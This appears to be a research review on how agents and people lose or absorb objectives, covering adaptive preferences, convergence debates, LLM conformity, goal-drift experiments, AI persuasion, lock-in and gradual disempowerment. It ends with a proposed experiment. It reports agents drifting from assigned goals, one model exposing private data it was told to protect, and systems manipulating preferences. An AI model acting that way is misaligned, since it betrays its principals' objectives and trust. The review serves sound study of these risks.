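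The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with lasting deprivation. People with little hope of improvement may learn to take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction hides how badly off they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although there was little reason to think the women were healthier. Sen proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* applies this idea to AI and argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as helping a person flourish.

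The main objection to Sen's approach is that somebody else decides which preferences count. When a person becomes disabled and adapts by valuing a different kind of life, it is presumptuous for an observer to call those new values second-rate. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the fox's. But the change itself may have produced that endorsement, as with the buyer's feelings about her new values.

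Carroll and colleagues make the difficulty precise. They let a person's preferences change over time and ask which version of the person should judge what an AI system does. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Before Bob believes them, he rates each showing at −100. The first one makes him a believer, and from then on he rates each showing at 100. Three showings then score as follows:

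| Whose preferences count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds to do so. Using his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

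The numbers alone can't show whether a change is good. The same table could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and many people would then favour his later preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgements change over time. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from others that it might ignore, and concludes that one has to understand what caused a change. Better information is one legitimate cause, but it doesn't cover every case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that aiming for what a person would want if fully informed gives no guidance when their informed preferences change too.

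People also have no original set of preferences, free from outside influence, to return to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form preferences through experience and that even making a choice can change them. Parents and schools deliberately shape children's values. People's answers also change with the wording of a question. For example, they are more likely to prefer a treatment when a doctor describes it by its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. The answer to "would you have accepted this beforehand?" may therefore depend on who words the question. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should limit how AI systems influence preferences rather than try to satisfy fixed ones, and that people should endorse any changes on reflection.

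Asking for approval at every step isn't enough either. Suppose the hospital's agent will accept one more day between deliveries in return for a small discount, and after a month it regards the new interval as normal. 29 such steps turn daily deliveries into one delivery every 30 days. The agent approves each step, even though it would have refused the combined deal at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find a flaw in each. The most cautious, unambiguous desirability, permits the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it. In the delivery example, weekly deliveries pass because they are worth 6 to the hospital by both its old and its new objective, compared with 3 for no deal. Monthly deliveries fail because they are worth 0 by the original objective. This requirement would have prevented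 the hospital's loss, but it can also prevent good changes. The buyer who learned about the unpaid wages now pays more for gloves, so the version of her that cared only about price would reject the conversation. In Bob's case, the requirement permits the system only to leave him alone.

This makes the requirement a useful safeguard where one party profits from changing another, as the supplier does, but a poor rule for teachers or friends. Someone still has to judge which influences are acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

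### Would reasonable agents converge anyway?

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one is entitled to assume that rational agents would agree on a single set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. The paper calls this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. If it were true, assimilation might seem only a faster way to reach a result the agents would have reached by themselves.

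They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Similarly, one can build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent. They think such a theory fits the evidence better, because some disagreements persist among people who have plenty of education, information and time. Christians and Buddhists have long differed over whether there is a soul, and societies differ over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort.

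Leibo and colleagues argue that practical arrangements such as courts, property rules and habits of compromise hold a society together. People can obey a judge or a law while still disagreeing with it. This is the opposite of assimilation as this report uses the term, because people change their behaviour but keep their objectives. Leibo and colleagues would therefore let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and spread authority over those systems among many bodies.

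The best-known proposal that relies on some convergence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". A reader of a forum version of the paper objected that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't impose agreement, because the AI would act only where people's values cohere. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody would have to do the calculation, and that people can't easily tell which of their own values are widely shared and which are peculiar to their culture. To an outsider, the result could look just like imposed agreement. This is a strong objection to any particular team building such a system, but it doesn't show that people's values would fail to converge.

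Another reader suggested choosing the outcomes that people would be happiest with in hindsight, and thought these might be fairly universal. Bob's case shows the danger of this approach, since he is perfectly happy in hindsight. Leibo and colleagues object that people can't coordinate now around something they will only learn later.

Defenders of convergence can fairly reply that nobody has observed people under anything like ideal conditions, so past disagreement is weak evidence against convergence. Yet even some writers who hope for moral progress don't count on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, argues that even under reasonably good conditions, we shouldn't expect people to converge on wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and on seeing correctly what it is. It rejects two arguments for optimism, one from today's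 moral agreement and one from past moral progress. MacAskill's summary adds that groups which agree only partly might still get close to the best future by compromising and trading.

The view of Leibo and colleagues also has an internal difficulty, because they say in reply to the forum objections that conventions, norms and institutions produce personal values. If so, agents that deal with each other every day under shared rules may come to want the same things, and the stronger side will probably have more say in the rules. Disagreement in general may be permanent even if particular communities lose their own values. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out assimilation, and it gives a reason to watch for it.

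### Would the strongest agent win?

Some writers on AI risk expect differences to disappear for another reason. They argue that an agent that sees further ahead can steer towards situations that give it even more control, so in a mixed population the most capable agents end up deciding everything. Competition adds to the effect. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One increases its resources by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends part of its income on protecting weaker neighbours and increases its resources by 8 per cent. The generous agent has about 14 per cent of their combined resources after 100 years and about 2.5 per cent after 200, even if no one persuades or attacks it.

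One reply is that competition has not always favoured the ruthless. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values came out of evolutionary competition, so they aren't an arbitrary exception to it. He also describes how rivals band together against anyone who is taking over. But people evolved among others of roughly similar strength, whose help they needed, so that history is weak evidence of how agents would treat neighbours that can neither help nor threaten them.

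Leibo and colleagues accept that some agents will seek power and think the main danger is that one agent or a close coalition gets too much of it. They therefore want institutions with many centres of authority that can monitor and punish each other. In the growth example, a rule that made both agents contribute to protection would remove the generous one's disadvantage. The rule works only if the others can detect an agent that secretly contributes less and are still strong enough to stop it. One reader of the forum version expected AI to far exceed humanity's combined thinking power by 2035 and thought people would not stay in control for long after that. If so, these institutions would have to be in place before any single agent became too powerful to punish.

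An agent can dominate its neighbours without assimilating them, by taking the resources they were using and leaving their objectives unchanged. But changing their objectives may be easier, since neighbours that share its objective don't resist.

### Sharing resources without sharing goals

Agents can often share resources while wanting different things, so they may not need to choose between merging and fighting. Two rival companies can rent computers in the same data centre without adopting each other's business plans. Suppose the hospital and the supplier each pay $100,000 a year for a warehouse, and one large warehouse would cost $140,000. If they rent it together and take half each, each saves $30,000 a year. They have to agree on the rent, the locks and where to divide the space, but each can decide what to store in its own half.

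Separate allocations work less well when one side cares about what happens on the other's half. It might worry that chemicals stored there will catch fire. More seriously, some people regard certain practices as atrocities and won't accept a border as a reason to ignore them. One forum reader raised this objection to Leibo and colleagues, who do allow for widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend such condemnation as a practical way to protect coexistence, which won't satisfy someone who thinks these acts are wrong even where they cause no instability.

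Trade can help when the differences are moral. *Moral trade*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Greg, who cares more about animal suffering, and Paul, who cares more about extreme poverty. If Greg gives money to fight poverty and Paul stops eating meat in return, each thinks the world has improved, though neither has changed his mind about which cause matters more.

A few game designers have tried to give people practice at this kind of coexistence. The blogger Screwtape, in *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive*, calls a game cohabitive if players want as many points as possible for themselves and don't care how many the others get. When the highest score wins, it can be worth giving up ten points to make every opponent lose twenty, but in a cohabitive game this is never worthwhile unless the damage earns the player something.

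Mako Yass describes such a board game in *peacewagers so far*. Each player moves two characters around a landscape and scores points according to cards that everyone can see. One player may score for forests and another for fields, which can't occupy the same tile. If they don't coordinate, they can spend the whole game turning one tile back and forth, because whoever stops first loses it. Neither then has time to repair holes elsewhere that cost them both points. If they agree to divide the land, both are free to make the repairs. The rules enforce any contract by removing the pieces and points of a player who breaks it. Yass admits that the same rule could enforce extortion, although nobody tried this in the test games.

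These games can teach people to bargain with someone whose goals they don't share, but so far the evidence is mostly the designers' own impressions. They also can't produce assimilation, because the cards fix each player's goals for the whole game. A designer could study assimilation by letting players' dealings change their cards, then scoring everyone twice, by their starting cards and by their final cards.

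## How objectives get absorbed: evidence from people and language models

A card can fix a player's objective in a board game, but outside the game an agent can lose its objective during a conversation or through tools that many people share. An objective can also lose its influence when institutions stop depending on the people who hold it. Researchers have studied all three routes, but most of their experiments measure something other than an objective.

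Suppose a hospital buyer switches from daily to monthly deliveries. She may have changed only her behaviour, because she was tired of arguing with the supplier. She may have changed her opinion and now believe that monthly deliveries are more reliable. Or she may have changed her objective and now care about the supplier's profit. Her order is the same in each case, but only a change of objective could amount to assimilation.

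### Agreeing with the group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When Asch had told everyone else in the room to give the same wrong answer, people gave it too about a third of the time. Psychologists distinguish such public compliance from private acceptance, in which a person comes to believe what the group says.

Language models conform too, and how much they conform depends on who can see their answers and who is in the majority. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. A model that simply found the group's answer convincing should vote the same way in private, so this points to compliance. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed more to a wrong answer when the majority belonged to their own group, and less when it belonged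 to another. Both results are evidence about behaviour, since they concern the answers that models gave.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside four openly available models for traces of answers the models had abandoned. Each question required an unstated middle step. For "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", the step is Spain and the answer is Madrid. A model first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Neither the agents nor the model mentioned Spain or Italy.

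As the model began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal state into the words it was closest to saying. They checked how often the original step was among the top 100, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. Each model faced between 476 and 668 questions that it had answered correctly alone. The last two columns of the table cover only the cases in which it gave in:

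| Model | Gave in to the group (%) | Original step readable, earlier answer visible | Original step readable, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models could therefore say "Rome" while still representing Spain. But they also represented the step behind the group's answer, and they could work out the original step again from the question alone, so Ni and Zou call the original step a represented premise, not a belief. Qwen3.5-4B also gave in 89 per cent of the time when its earlier answer was hidden, up from 8 per cent, so much of its apparent independence may have come from sticking to an answer it could see.

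*Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It compares each agent's public stance with its private answer in every round, while the group hears a persistent false claim. Agents often adopted the falsehood in private but rarely endorsed it in public. As far as private answers reveal opinions, the agents changed theirs, and an observer who read only the discussion would have missed most of that change.

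These experiments deal with facts rather than objectives. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) comes a little closer to objectives by using disputed policies, such as a return to the office five days a week. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents were told to oppose the policy privately. Across eight models, 64 to 94 per cent of these opponents were neutral or supportive in the group. Their instructions also said that they wanted to fit in, but conformity remained at 52 to 92 per cent without this instruction and without hints that they were in the minority. When one agent openly objected, most groups hardly changed.

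YS confirmed the agents' private views only before the discussion, so the experiment measures public behaviour and can't show whether those views changed. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity, which makes the agents look more submissive than a stricter rule would.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models readily adopted an answer close to their own but hardly ever a distant one, and ten other participants often had no more effect than five. The paper suggests that a group could move a model further through a series of small, plausible steps than through one large demand. The hospital's agent gave way like this when it agreed, 29 times, to add one more day between deliveries.

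### Goals that drift

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps to the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The researchers instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and no stock served both goals. News and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to switch. For example, a pension fund might write that it badly needed higher returns.

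The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

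In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. When the researchers added outside pressure to this test and asked GPT-4o mini its goal at the end, it usually named one that conflicted with its instructions.

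Arike and colleagues measured stated goals as well as behaviour. They think this apparent change of objective came mostly from the agents continuing the pattern of their own earlier moves. When they replaced those moves with nonsense, the agents most prone to drift also tended to be the most disrupted. Few of these correlations were statistically significant, so the explanation remains tentative.

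Newer models resist pressure much better but can still pick up another agent's drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same simulated fund, with ten runs per condition. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept essentially to its assigned goal for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the other models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. A hospital could have the same problem if it gave its new buying agent the old agent's transcripts.

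Even here, it isn't clear that the models absorbed an objective. In a longer test with a switch of goals, most of the models that took over recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the old stocks. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was only to put patients in order, most models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues measured behaviour, so some of what they count as drift may be poor execution.

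A model that drifts from its instructions can also be returning to an older objective. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs per condition. The instructions favoured one value over another, and comments in the code argued for the opposite. When told to put efficiency before security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more often as the tasks went on, and did so in every run by the ninth task. When told to put security first, it mostly complied, presumably because its training had already taught it to value security. A test that counts every departure from instructions as a lost objective would miss that the model was returning to one it already had. Values from training don't always prevail, however, since pressure led Grok Code Fast 1 to expose private data it had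 been told to protect.

The largest experiment on values in conversation suggests little drift, but most of its simulated people did not clearly express their assigned values at the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created 1,238 simulated people with values from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each had about six conversations with others from different cultures, and another language model judged which values they expressed. Depending on the model, only 32 to 45 per cent clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations. Between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent drifted after that.

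The low drift rates are weak evidence that the values were stable. Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with each agent's whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would partly average out. The judge saw the agents only in conversation, where they may have been polite or trying to persuade. Low drift could also mean that an agent never adopted its assigned values.

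### How long persuasion lasts

Experiments with people can measure opinions more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

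The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points on average compared with the control group. They beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. When the AI was limited to human speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The AI's strength seems to have come from making many factual claims quickly, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

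The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group's, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

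None of this shows a change of objective. Someone who has always cared about children may give more after learning what a pound can buy. Testing only straight after the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect nearly sevenfold, so a later test is needed too. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. That question matters more for assimilation, which usually takes many encounters.

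### Blending through shared tools

A shared tool can make people more alike without presenting any arguments. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both style and subject matter.

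The experiment measured behaviour, in the form of the text people wrote. A writer in a hurry may accept a suggestion and still prefer their own phrasing. A later essay written without suggestions would show whether the new style had become a habit, but even that would tell us more about taste than about objectives. A writer who hasn't changed can still influence others through the text, which people read and developers may use to train the next model.

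In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues propose that models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in what they generate and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, and they predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose everyone in a large group thinks a false claim is 52 per cent likely. A model learns this view from their writing and repeats it, and everyone mistakes the repetition for new evidence. Independent evidence adds up on the scale L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives to the claim. If each round of reading the model's output raises L by 10 per cent, then without any new evidence, everyone thinks the claim is 70 per cent likely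 after 25 rounds and more than 99.9 per cent likely after 50.

Contrary evidence can stop L from growing if it reduces L by more than 0.1L each round. After 25 rounds L is 11 times as large, so the evidence must be 11 times as strong as at the start. People who recognise the echo and ignore it avoid the problem.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed records of how people use GPT models and found sudden, lasting falls in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. This fits their hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses. What people type into a chatbot is only indirect evidence of their opinions, and even weaker evidence that their objectives converge.

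### When nobody changes their mind

Selection can change what a group does even if every member keeps the same objective. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition with nothing to make cooperation advantageous, cooperation almost vanished, although no individual model had changed.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument has six steps:

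1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also do so without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push institutions to rely on people less. Both kinds of influence then weaken.
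4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to put things right in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, without any sudden breakthrough in AI and without any hostile system.

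Suppose a state gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses 7 per cent of its revenue. If automation cuts the share from wage taxes to 10 per cent, the same protest costs the state only 1 per cent. Ministers then have less reason to listen to citizens, even if both groups want what they wanted before.

In this route, unlike the others, people keep their objectives. But the objective that an institution serves in practice changes, so people's aims lose their influence. The paper makes an argument about the future and doesn't measure a change of objective, opinion or behaviour.

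One objection is that influence needn't depend on usefulness. Retired people do no paid work, but they have votes and savings, and politicians court them. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a responsive democracy. These cases show that the third step isn't inevitable, but they only partly answer the concern. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. People also staff the courts and police that protect votes and savings today, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which people might no longer do those jobs.

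Another objection is that people will have their own AI assistants, which could warn them and help them organise. This may help, but even loyal assistants don't remove the incentive to automate. Every firm may prefer a world in which most people have jobs and still gain by replacing its own staff, much as both sides gained by cheating in the glove sale. The assistants would have to help their principals agree on binding rules. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar, calling for regulation and international coordination.

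*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The assumption is doubtful, because mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt the investment that progress depends on. But an interruption would help only if it came while people still had enough influence to use the time. These accounts give good reason to expect people's bargaining power to weaken if institutions need them less, but less reason to think the loss would be permanent.

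### Following one objective from start to finish

Few studies track whether an agent keeps its original objective during long interaction with another agent that has a different one. In the simulated fund, the pressure came from scripted messages. Atif and colleagues had simulated people talk to each other but did not test them alone afterwards. Evaluators also have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

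An experiment could fill this gap by giving two agents different objectives and measuring how much weight each places on the other's. Suppose the hospital's agent values an option at wh + (1 − w)s, where h is what the option is worth to the hospital and s is what it is worth to the supplier. An agent that gives no weight to the supplier has w = 1. The experimenter could offer the hospital's agent a choice between an option worth 10 to the hospital and nothing to the supplier, and one worth 4 to the hospital and 8 to the supplier. The agent will choose the first if w is above about 0.57. A series of such choices with different numbers would narrow down w.

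The experiment would have four stages:

1. Test each agent alone, with choices in several wordings, and exclude any that don't follow their stated objective.
2. Save a copy of each agent.
3. Have the two agents complete 200 joint tasks, such as agreeing on delivery schedules, while each keeps its own notes. For comparison, other agents do the same tasks alone or with a partner that shares their objective.
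4. Test each agent alone again, on unfamiliar products and with nobody to please. Do this once with its notes and once without them, and repeat both tests later.

If the hospital's agent made concessions throughout the joint tasks but still has w = 1 when tested alone, only its behaviour changed. If w has fallen to 0.3 with the notes but returns to 1 without them, the change depends on the notes. We would expect this of a language model with fixed parameters, and it would still matter in practice because working agents usually keep their notes. If w stays low without the notes, as it might in an agent that also trains on its past interactions, the objective itself has probably changed.

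To check whether the partner caused the change, researchers could vary the partner's objective between runs and see whether w changes with it. *ValueFlow* (2026) describes a similar technique of changing one agent's values in a controlled way and tracing how the change spreads to other agents.

A lower w could also result from a fair compromise or from good reasons. To help check this, the researchers could show the saved copy the whole record, including where the process ended, and ask whether it would have agreed to begin. Nobody can ask a person's earlier self this question. The researchers should ask the copy in several wordings and also offer it real choices between starting and refusing.

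The experiment would need more runs than most of the studies above. If joint work changed the objective of one agent in 20, an experiment with 20 pairs would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no change in any of the hospital's agents. With 100 pairs, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent.
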